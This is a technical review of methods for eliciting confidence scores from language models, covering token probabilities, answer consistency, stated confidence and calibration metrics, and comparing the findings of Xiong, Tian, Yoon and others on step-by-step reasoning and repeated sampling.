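# Eliciting confidence from language models through step-by-step reasoning and dialogue between models

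## What a confidence score is and how it is judged

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be right. False answers usually read as fluently as true ones, so a lawyer who asks for a precedent or a patient who asks about a dosage cannot tell from the wording whether the reply needs checking. Researchers have tried asking models for confidence scores, but the scores tend to be too high. They have therefore also tried having a model reason step by step before it gives a score, and having several models question one another.

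A confidence score can help users decide which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. One is less confident on most of its errors, so a user can check its low-confidence answers and rely on the rest. The other is equally confident throughout, so the user can't tell which answers to check. Software agents also need some signal for when to proceed, ask or stop, because they act on a model's output without a person reading it. Developers rarely publish measurements of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no such measurement. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included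 one.

### Three sources of a score

The oldest source is the probability that the model computes for each token as it writes. For a question *x* and an answer *y* of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product

$$p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}),$$

in which the model computes each token's probability from the question and the tokens already written. Long answers get small products, so researchers often take the *T*-th root to compare answers of different lengths. On multiple-choice questions they can simply compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. The difficulty with free text is that these are probabilities of wordings. "Paris", "It is Paris" and "The capital is Paris" make the same claim but divide the probability among them, so each may score low although the model almost never names another city.

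Agreement among repeated answers avoids that problem. The researcher asks the same question *M* times, with some randomness in how the model picks its tokens, and counts how often the answer comes out the same. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, define this consistency score as the share of repeats that match the answer under scrutiny:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{k}{M},$$

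where *k* is the number of matching repeats. Eight matches in ten repeats give 0.8. The score rests on the assumption that a model gives stable answers where it has the knowledge and varying ones where it is guessing. That can fail, since a model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten. It also costs *M* runs of the model where a single answer costs one.

The third source is stated confidence, where the prompt asks for a probability and the model writes one next to its answer. This takes one run and works with any model that produces text. The weakness is that the number is itself generated text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a bad number can mean either that the model has no usable information about its own uncertainty or that it has the information but expresses it badly.

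In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared confidence scores on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities came closest to the real rate of right answers, agreement among repeated answers came next, and stated numbers did worst. Multiple choice suits token probabilities best, though, and the ranking is fragile in other formats. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when measuring its token probability. Across five open models and four sets of questions, this changed the difference in calibration error between the two scores by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average difference itself (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, it reversed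 which score looked better.

The comparison does not matter in practice for many of the most widely used models, because their developers do not release token probabilities. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, found that OpenAI had withdrawn them for its reasoning models, Google had disabled them on Gemini 3.x and Anthropic had never offered them. On GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they could run none of the 13 methods in their benchmark that need a model's internal values. Anthropic's developer page *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for token probabilities as "ignored". A developer did report getting token probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, in a post on OpenAI's forum titled *GPT-5.1/5.2*, but OpenAI withholds them for the later GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, according to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026).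 Outside users of these models have to estimate confidence from repeated answers or the model's own statement.

### The origin of stated confidence

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans showed a model giving calibrated confidence in its own answers in ordinary language, which to their knowledge no one had done before. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, and arithmetic questions, which a program can generate and check. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of task, from addition to naming a prime below a given number.

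GPT-3 did not produce useful confidence scores on its own, so Lin and colleagues trained it further on about 10,000 examples. Each example had an addition or subtraction question, GPT-3's answer, and a confidence label. The label was GPT-3's actual success rate on questions of that type, so if it got 30% of a certain kind of subtraction right, every answer of that kind was labeled 30. They acknowledge that this method is crude. If applied to multiplication, it might give 10 × 10 = 100 a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit products wrong.

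They then tested the model on questions unlike those in its training, measuring the average squared gap between the stated number and the outcome (lower is better). On questions with several correct answers, the stated numbers scored 0.220, against 0.374 for token probabilities and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the stated numbers scored 0.155, about the same as the constant guess at 0.153 and clearly worse than token probabilities at 0.104. The 2022 result showed that a model can learn to state a meaningful number, but left open whether that number is better than the alternatives.

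Lin and colleagues held GPT-3's answers fixed and trained only the confidence, so any improvement they measured was an improvement in the confidence score. Later researchers mostly used prompts instead of training, and prompts often change both the answer and the score.

### Calibration and discrimination

Judging a confidence score requires both the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ for each answer, where $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most of the evidence therefore comes from multiple-choice questions, short factual questions, mathematics and code, where people can check whether an answer is right. Researchers have not agreed on how to define either value for an essay or a long report.

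A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of all answers with confidence 0.8 are right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers and doesn't show which 80% are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and it depends only on the order of the scores. Overconfidence is a calibration failure in which average confidence is higher than accuracy.

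Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. The researcher sorts the *N* answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin *m*, so that fuller bins weigh more. Zero is perfect.

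For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a way of plotting it, but it has a simpler meaning. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-}).$$

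A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. The score depends on both properties, and a forecaster minimises it on average only by stating the true probability. By contrast, a model can bring its ECE close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

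The measures can give very different results. For example, suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Scorer A gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.70. Scorer B gives the seven right answers 0.95 and the three wrong ones 0.85.

| | Seven right answers | Three wrong answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Scorer B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.22 |

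All of Scorer A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) / 10 = 0.21.

Scorer B's answers fall into two bins. The upper bin holds seven answers, all correct, with a gap of 0.05, and the lower bin holds three, all wrong, with a gap of 0.85. The average gap, weighted by bin size, is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. The AUROC is 1 because every correct answer has a higher confidence score than every wrong one. The Brier score is (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.85²) / 10, or about 0.22.

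Scorer A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user who wants to know which three answers to check. Scorer B picks out those three exactly, but a user who takes its 0.85 at face value will trust three answers that are all false. A credible score needs to be calibrated and to separate true answers from false ones. The Brier score is nearly equal for the two scorers, so it would not have revealed either fault on its own. ECE and AUROC together reveal both faults, which is why *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both metrics.

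Misleading score values are easier to repair than scores that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. With enough answers already marked right or wrong, a researcher can learn that this scorer's 0.95 means "right" and its 0.85 means "wrong", and relabel the scores. Relabelling cannot help Scorer A because its ten scores are identical. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment because it ignores the scores' actual values. That seems right for someone who has to weigh a single answer, but less so for someone who has a hundred answers and time to check ten.

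ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With five bins instead of ten, Scorer B's two values fall in the same bin, from 0.8 to 1.0, where average confidence is 0.92 and accuracy is 0.70. Scorer B's ECE then drops from 0.29 to 0.22, even though no score has changed.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern similar to Scorer B's in models without extended reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, these models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they had to choose the nearest one. The options gave the models a clue to whether they were right, which raised their AUROC without improving their judgement of their own knowledge. Coarse confidence scores are also common more broadly. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the scores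 from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, against 61.1% for reasoning models. Such rounding produces many ties, which do not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Step-by-step reasoning and dialogue

In step-by-step elicitation, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer and its confidence. The simplest method is a prompt, such as the one Xiong and colleagues used, that tells the model to analyse the question step by step first. Since late 2024, developers have also trained reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains of thought in which they try alternatives, check results and revise earlier steps. The hope is that the reasoning contains evidence about the answer that the model can use when it states its confidence. A failed check, or another answer that the model can't rule out, is a reason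 for lower confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether the particular answer it reached is correct.

Dialogue adds a second model, or a second copy of the same one. In cross-examination, which Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, one model questions another about a claim and then judges whether the claim is true. In debate, several models exchange answers and arguments over multiple rounds and may revise their answers. The confidence score can come from the examiner's verdict, the number of models that agree at the end, or the confidence they state after the last round. One reason to use a second model is that models judge their own work leniently. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which chat models were more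 confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Only experiments can show whether another copy of the model judges more strictly or misses the same errors.

Both techniques can also make the answers more accurate, which makes it harder to tell whether they improve the confidence score. Suppose a model states 0.92 for every answer and gets 70% right. Its ECE is 0.22 and its Brier score is 0.26. If reasoning at length or debating raises its accuracy to 90% and it still states 0.92 every time, the ECE drops to 0.02 and the Brier score to 0.09, while the AUROC stays at 0.5. Two of the three measures improve greatly, but the confidence score still can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. The most direct way to test whether a technique improves the score itself is to hold the answers fixed, as Lin and colleagues did. Where the technique changes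 the answers, the next best evidence comes from AUROC and from questions on which accuracy hardly changes.

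## The view that step-by-step prompts help a little and repeated answers help more

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tried to improve confidence scores through prompting, without training the model or reading its token probabilities. They concluded that the confidence models state is far too high, that better prompts partly correct this, and that asking the same question several times does more to show which answers are wrong. They recommend combining the repeated answers with the confidence the model states for each. They presented the work in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and later studies have reused their prompts.

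They tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model built on Meta's earlier LLaMA. All five are now several generations old. The questions came from eight datasets, and each had a single right answer. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems. Date Understanding and Object Counting test reasoning about dates and quantities. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Sports Understanding tests everyday sports knowledge, and Professional Law and Business Ethics contain exam questions.

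### Five ways of asking for a number

Each of the five prompts defines confidence as how likely the model thinks its answer is to be true. The plain prompt asks for only an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation. The chain-of-thought prompt asks for the same two things after a step-by-step analysis. Xiong and colleagues reasoned that understanding a problem better should help a model estimate its own certainty better.

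In self-probing, the model answers a question in one chat. In a new chat, it sees the question again with its answer presented as a "possible answer", and has to reason briefly about how likely that answer is to be correct. The idea comes from the observation that people find mistakes more easily in others' work than in their own. The new chat doesn't contain the reasoning that led to the answer, so the model cannot simply continue it. Of the five prompts, self-probing is the closest to cross-examination, although it consists of one question with no follow-up.

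The multi-step prompt asks the model to break its solution into steps and to state a confidence for each one. Xiong and colleagues then multiply the step confidences:

$$C_{\text{multi-step}} = C_1 \times C_2 \times \cdots \times C_n.$$

Five steps at 95% each give 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This product is the right probability if the steps fail independently and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. Real solutions often violate both conditions, since a misreading in the first step can affect every later one, and a slip may not change the answer. The result also depends on how many steps the model divides its work into. The same solution written as ten steps at 95% each would get about 60%.

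The top-K prompt asks for the model's *K* best guesses and a probability for each, again without explanation. The most probable guess becomes the answer. Listing several guesses should make it harder for the model to put nearly all the probability on one. Xiong and colleagues took this prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which reached a more favourable view of stated confidence.

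### Results with the plain prompt

With the plain prompt, most stated confidence values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, whether the answer was right or wrong. The averages over the eight datasets were as follows.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

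Larger and more accurate models generally did better, but GPT-4's AUROC of 0.627 is much closer to guessing than to perfect ranking. Its score ranged from 0.81 on GSM8K to 0.52 on Object Counting.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models imitate the way people talk about confidence, because human writing also favours high, round percentages. Telling ChatGPT to be cautious had almost no effect, though it might have lowered the percentages if they were only a matter of tone. ECE was 0.281 with a prompt that began by calling the model a "cautious GPT" and 0.274 with one that called it a "confident GPT". AUROC was 0.595 and 0.568 respectively.

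Access to token probabilities would have helped only somewhat. In a comparison on GPT-3, Xiong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.522 for stated confidence and 0.605 for methods that use token probabilities. They call the gap narrow, and neither method scored high enough for a user to find the wrong answers reliably.

### How chain of thought lowers the calibration error

Chain of thought reduced ECE on four of the five datasets for which Xiong and colleagues give detailed GPT-3.5 results. Each cell in the table below gives the value for the plain prompt, then for chain of thought. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if confidence was higher than accuracy in every bin, and is an upper limit on it otherwise.

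| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28% → 80.3% | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 0.94 → 0.90 |
| Date Understanding | 47% → 73.2% | 0.48 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.57 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| StrategyQA | 65.8% → 67.9% | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Professional Law | 45.5% → 51.7% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.90 → 0.89 |
| Business Ethics | 67% → 61% | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.90 → 0.91 |

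The sum in the last column stayed between 0.89 and 0.96 with either prompt, even though accuracy ranged from 28% to 80%. GPT-3.5 kept stating about the same confidence, and its ECE fell where its accuracy rose closer to that confidence. The reverse happened in Business Ethics, where accuracy fell by six points and ECE rose by seven.

Chain of thought also didn't improve the ranking of answers. The average AUROC over the five datasets fell from 0.576 to 0.554. That small fall is uncertain because the paper's main table lists the plain prompt's AUROC on Date Understanding as 0.57 instead of 0.65, which would make the averages almost equal.

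The clearest case is GPT-4 on GSM8K, where it solved 93.6% of the problems with chain of thought and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was therefore 1 − 0.936 = 0.064, which looks close to ideal. But because every answer had the same confidence score, its AUROC was 0.5, and the scores could not be used to find the 6.4% of answers that were wrong.

GPT-4 had done better than that with the plain prompt, where its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.81, although its ECE was 0.31. Part of the loss probably comes from a change in the kind of errors the model makes. A model that isn't allowed to write out its working has to guess at the harder problems, and a guess may be easy to recognise. When it works through every problem, its remaining mistakes are in solutions that looked sound as it wrote them. These mistakes are harder to detect, but they are also the ones a user of an accurate model most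 needs to be warned about.

### The other prompts

Unlike chain of thought, top-K prompting lowered the stated confidence. On Business Ethics, GPT-3.5 got 67% right with either the plain or the top-K prompt, but top-K reduced ECE from 0.23 to 0.124 and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.733, so the improvement came from the confidence scores. The pattern was similar on StrategyQA and Professional Law, where accuracy was slightly lower and AUROC was eight or nine points higher.

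Top-K does less well on GSM8K. The top-K prompt forbids written working, and GPT-3.5 solved only 22.8% of the problems, compared with 80.3% under chain of thought. AUROC was 0.585, below the plain prompt's 0.65. Xiong and colleagues report the ECE as 0.196 in two tables and as 0.398 in another, without explaining the difference. Both values are well below the plain prompt's 0.66.

The multi-step prompt gave mixed results on GPT-3.5. It raised the average AUROC from 0.554 with ordinary chain of thought to 0.600, mostly because of Date Understanding, where AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72 and accuracy fell by almost ten points. Average ECE barely changed, but ECE on GSM8K more than doubled, from 0.10 to 0.22, so multiplying the step confidences did not correct the overall level of confidence.

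No prompt was consistently best. Xiong and colleagues ranked the methods across the five types of task and found that self-probing gave the most consistent improvement on GPT-4, while top-K did best on GPT-3.5. The gains from all the prompts were smaller on GPT-4. Asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step did little for the quality of its confidence scores, though Yoon, Kim and colleagues later reported better results for models trained to reason at length.

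### Asking the same question several times

Xiong and colleagues obtained repeated answers in three ways. Self-random sampling sends the model the same prompt several times at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to its choice of words. Paraphrasing rewords the question each time. Misleading sampling adds a hint that suggests a randomly generated answer, such as "I think the answer should be ...". People who are sure of something tend to stick to it when someone suggests otherwise, and the researchers expected models to do the same.

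The following table compares one stated confidence with the agreement among five self-random answers, on GPT-3.5 with the chain-of-thought prompt in both cases.

| Questions | ECE, one stated number | ECE, five answers | AUROC, one stated number | AUROC, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.548 | 0.927 |
| Business Ethics | 0.300 | 0.207 | 0.560 | 0.790 |
| Professional Law | 0.397 | 0.260 | 0.522 | 0.656 |
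| Date Understanding | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.574 | 0.668 |
| StrategyQA | 0.220 | 0.233 | 0.598 | 0.608 |
| Average as printed | 0.250 | 0.187 | 0.564 | 0.730 |

The largest improvement in the study is on GSM8K, where the score rises from 0.548, which is close to guessing, to 0.927, which is fairly dependable for finding wrong answers. The reported average rises from 0.564 to 0.730, although the five values behind the lower figure average 0.560. Without GSM8K, the average still rises from 0.56 to 0.68, so arithmetic doesn't account for the whole effect.

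The gain probably depends on how many different wrong answers a question allows. Two faulty solutions to a word problem usually end in different numbers, while correct solutions all end in the same one. StrategyQA allows only "yes" and "no", so wrong answers to a question always match too. A model that answered each question five times by tossing a coin would give the same answer at least four times on 37.5% of questions. That fits the very small improvement on StrategyQA, from 0.598 to 0.608.

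Self-random sampling had the best average AUROC, ahead of misleading hints (0.696) and paraphrases (0.692). Misleading hints had a slightly lower ECE, at 0.173. Paraphrasing did badly on GSM8K, with an ECE of 0.352, perhaps because rewording an arithmetic problem can turn it into a different problem. Xiong and colleagues also varied the strength of the hints on StrategyQA and concluded that tentative ones work best, but the evidence is thin. AUROC was 0.620 for tentative hints, 0.614 for confident ones and 0.608 for hints that cited an outside source, which had the lowest ECE.

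In a test of 1 to 13 answers with misleading hints, AUROC rose with the number of answers and then levelled off. The best number of answers for ECE varied, and was about four for Business Ethics. The five-answer method also changes the final answer by choosing the one with the highest combined confidence, so part of the fall in ECE may again come from a change in accuracy.

### Three ways of combining the answers

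Consistency measures only the share of answers that agree. Suppose a model answers a question three times and replies A with 90% confidence, A with 80% and B with 70%. The consistency of A is 2/3. With five answers, the score can take only six values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), which leaves many ties and limits how well it can match accuracy.

Avg-Conf weights each answer by the confidence stated with it. If $c_i$ is the confidence stated with answer $y_i$, the score for answer *y* is

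$$\text{Avg-Conf}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = y} c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i}.$$

In the example this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7), or 0.71. The name is misleading, since the result is a share of the total confidence and not an average. Overconfidence that inflates every number by the same factor cancels out, so halving all three would still give 0.71. The stated numbers also have no effect when all the answers agree, so five identical answers score 1 whether the model stated 95% or 20% each time.

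Pair-Rank works with top-K responses and uses only the order of the guesses, on the assumption that a model ranks its candidates better than it estimates their probabilities. It looks for a probability *P* for each candidate that best accounts for the orders in which the candidates appeared. If the model drew its guesses one after another from those probabilities, without repeating any, the chance that candidate *u* comes before candidate *v* would be

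$$\Pr(u \text{ before } v) = \frac{P(u)}{P(u) + P(v)}.$$

A guess that appears in a response ranks above one that does not. The program adjusts the probabilities to make the observed rankings as likely as possible. If there are two guesses and four of five responses put A first, *P*(A) is 0.8. If all five put A first, *P*(A) approaches 1.

### The recommendation and the evidence for it

Xiong and colleagues recommend the top-K prompt with self-random sampling, followed by either Avg-Conf or Pair-Rank. They chose top-K because it did best on GPT-3.5 and came close to self-probing on GPT-4 without needing a second session. They prefer Pair-Rank when the exact confidence value matters, as in calculating expected risk, and Avg-Conf for finding errors. The table below gives their results for the three rules on GPT-4, with ECE first and AUROC second in each cell.

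| Questions | Consistency | Avg-Conf | Pair-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.048 / 0.844 | 0.100 / 0.410 | 0.074 / 0.803 |
| Professional Law | 0.211 / 0.662 | 0.144 / 0.680 | 0.153 / 0.665 |
| Date Understanding | 0.060 / 0.689 | 0.077 / 0.727 | 0.085 / 0.674 |
| Sports Understanding | 0.134 / 0.603 | 0.106 / 0.648 | 0.028 / 0.619 |
| StrategyQA | 0.135 / 0.654 | 0.059 / 0.705 | 0.035 / 0.621 |
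| Business Ethics | 0.132 / 0.563 | 0.202 / 0.844 | 0.038 / 0.676 |
| Mean as printed | 0.120 / 0.669 | 0.148 / 0.669 | 0.069 / 0.676 |

The evidence supports the claim that Pair-Rank is the better-calibrated rule. Its mean ECE of 0.069 is well below that of consistency, and it had the lowest ECE on three of the six datasets. The ECE of 0.028 that Xiong and colleagues say it can achieve comes from only one dataset, Sports Understanding.

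The case for Avg-Conf is weaker. It had the highest AUROC on five datasets, but it scored 0.41 on GSM8K, so wrong answers there tended to get higher confidence than right ones. That result lowers its mean to 0.669, the same as plain consistency and slightly below Pair-Rank. Without GSM8K, the means would be 0.72 for Avg-Conf, 0.63 for consistency and 0.65 for Pair-Rank. Xiong and colleagues don't explain the failure. The top-K prompt can't be the whole reason, because the other two rules also used it and did well on the same problems. On GPT-3.5 with chain of thought, Avg-Conf reached 0.925 on GSM8K, and its average over five datasets was slightly higher than consistency's (0.745 against 0.730).

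The paper also prints the wrong average ECE for Avg-Conf, giving 0.148 when the six values average 0.115. This may be a copying error, since 0.148 is the mean for Avg-Conf on GPT-3.5 in another of the paper's tables. The error changes the comparison, because Avg-Conf would be worse calibrated than consistency at 0.148 but is slightly better at 0.115.

The recommendation also has a problem with accuracy. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that top-K improves accuracy less than chain of thought does, but argue that repeated sampling makes up for it. On GSM8K, the difference for a single GPT-3.5 answer was 57 percentage points, a large gap for a vote among five answers to close. Based on their evidence, repeating the chain-of-thought prompt and counting agreement seems safer for problems that need written working.

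### A more favourable view of stated confidence

Tian and colleagues published their study a month before Xiong and colleagues and reported that models could often state well-calibrated confidence scores if asked in the right way. They studied models trained on human ratings of their replies, a step that can make token probabilities less well calibrated. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

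The top-K prompt draws on psychological research from the 1980s, in which people became less overconfident when they considered the opposite of what they believed. Tian and colleagues compared it with a prompt for a single guess and with the share of ten repeated answers that matched the most common one, which is essentially consistency. They used this share to estimate the model's own answer probabilities, which most of the developers did not release. The ECE values for ChatGPT and GPT-4 were as follows.

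| Model and method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ten repeats | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, ten repeats | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among ten answers in every column, and took a tenth as many runs. Asking for four guesses helped most on SciQ and TruthfulQA, where overconfidence was greatest. It did little for ChatGPT on TriviaQA and made GPT-4 slightly worse there.

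The two studies disagree less than they seem to about whether repeated answers help more. In Xiong and colleagues' GPT-3.5 results, a single top-K response had an average ECE of 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 for five chain-of-thought answers, though top-K's average is 0.246 in the version of their results with the higher ECE on GSM8K. The five answers were clearly ahead only in AUROC, at 0.730 against 0.652.

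Tian and colleagues measured how accurate the remaining answers are as a user discards more and more of the least confident ones, rather than AUROC. Their measure depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the ranking. By that measure, ten repeats and four guesses scored similarly for ChatGPT on TriviaQA (0.869 and 0.896) and SciQ (0.752 and 0.763). Other models gave different results. For Claude 1 on TriviaQA, repeats scored 0.915 and a single stated guess scored 0.839. Tian and colleagues did not test arithmetic, where Xiong and colleagues found the greatest advantage for repeats, and they left open whether their own conclusions apply to reasoning.

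The two groups agree on chain of thought. Tian and colleagues tried three versions of it on ChatGPT and found no noticeable improvement in calibration on any of the three datasets. This is to be expected if chain of thought lowers ECE mainly by raising accuracy, since writing out steps adds little when a question asks for a fact. But their main chain-of-thought prompt asked for only a one-sentence explanation, so it was a limited test of step-by-step reasoning.

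### Later tests of the prompts

Prompt wording explains part of the difference between the studies. In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tested prompts from both on the same 10 datasets and 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Tian and colleagues' prompt for one guess asks for a "best guess" and the probability that it is correct, from 0 to 1. It produced better-calibrated numbers, particularly on large models, than Xiong and colleagues' plain prompt, which asks for an answer and a confidence level from 0 to 100. For small models, the most effective change Yang and colleagues found was asking for a probability instead of a confidence score. Asking for four ranked guesses improved calibration on large models but harmed it on small ones.

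Yang and colleagues also found that larger models had lower ECE, mostly because they were more accurate and to a much smaller extent because they stated lower confidence. The pattern was the same when a single model used chain of thought.

The calibration gain from top-K has held up on newer models. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested a version with three guesses on five models, including GPT-oss-120B, Grok-3 Mini and Llama 3.3, using SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions. They scored each answer by how useful its confidence *s* would be to someone deciding whether to rely on it. A right answer scores *s* and a wrong one scores *s* + ln(1 − *s*), so a wrong answer scores about −0.2 at 50% confidence and −3.6 at 99%. Declining to answer scores 0. Top-K gave the best score for all five models, and raised Llama 3.3's score from −2.97 to −0.25.

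All five scores were still negative, so a person who acted on the stated numbers would have done worse on average than one who ignored every answer. ECE improved, but accuracy and the ranking of answers stayed largely the same. Wu and colleagues also corrected the ordinary stated numbers with a rule learned from answers already marked right or wrong, which raised Llama 3.3's score to 0.02, higher than top-K had achieved. Top-K is not the strongest remedy for overconfidence when such marked answers are available.

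Researchers still use chain of thought as a standard part of prompts that ask for a confidence score, as in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025). Wang and Zhang made it the default for the 24 methods they compared on four newer models, including GPT-5-mini, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026). They found that no method was best in every setting, though methods that combine several signals generally did well.

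## The view that self-correcting reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate

Xiong and colleagues found that a step-by-step prompt improved an ordinary model's calibration mainly by making its answers more accurate. Yoon and colleagues argue that reasoning models gain a further benefit from what they call slow thinking, in which the model tries other answers, expresses doubt about its steps and goes back over them. Their work, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, is the strongest experimental case for having a model reason before it states its confidence.

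In one example, the researchers gave the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B the question of which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. They interrupted its reasoning at many points to get its answer and confidence. The answer was always Cleisthenes, which is correct. Its confidence rose when the model wrote that Cleisthenes created the council, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again once it had ruled Pericles out.

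### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

The study compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. The questions in TriviaQA and NonambigQA have short factual answers. The other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two difficult multiple-choice exams. The researchers prompted each model to solve the problem, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten labelled ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence even when prompted to, so the researchers inserted a sentence to start the assessment.

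The two trivia sets matter most because long reasoning does little to help a model recall a fact. Both models in a pair therefore have similar accuracy, so better answers can't explain a better score. The table shows the results for GLM-4 and its reasoning counterpart GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
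| TriviaQA | GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-Z1 | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.85 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-4 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 | 0.89 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-Z1 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 | 0.78 |

On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1's accuracy was seven percentage points lower, but its ECE was also lower. The last column gives an upper limit on average confidence, which is 11 points lower for GLM-Z1 on this dataset, so the model probably stated lower confidence. Its AUROC was higher on both datasets.

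Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The three exceptions are AUROC results on multiple-choice questions, where the answer options favour the ordinary models. The count seems to leave out ECE on the multiple-choice sets, which is reported only in the appendix. There, R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). Including that result would reduce the count to 32.

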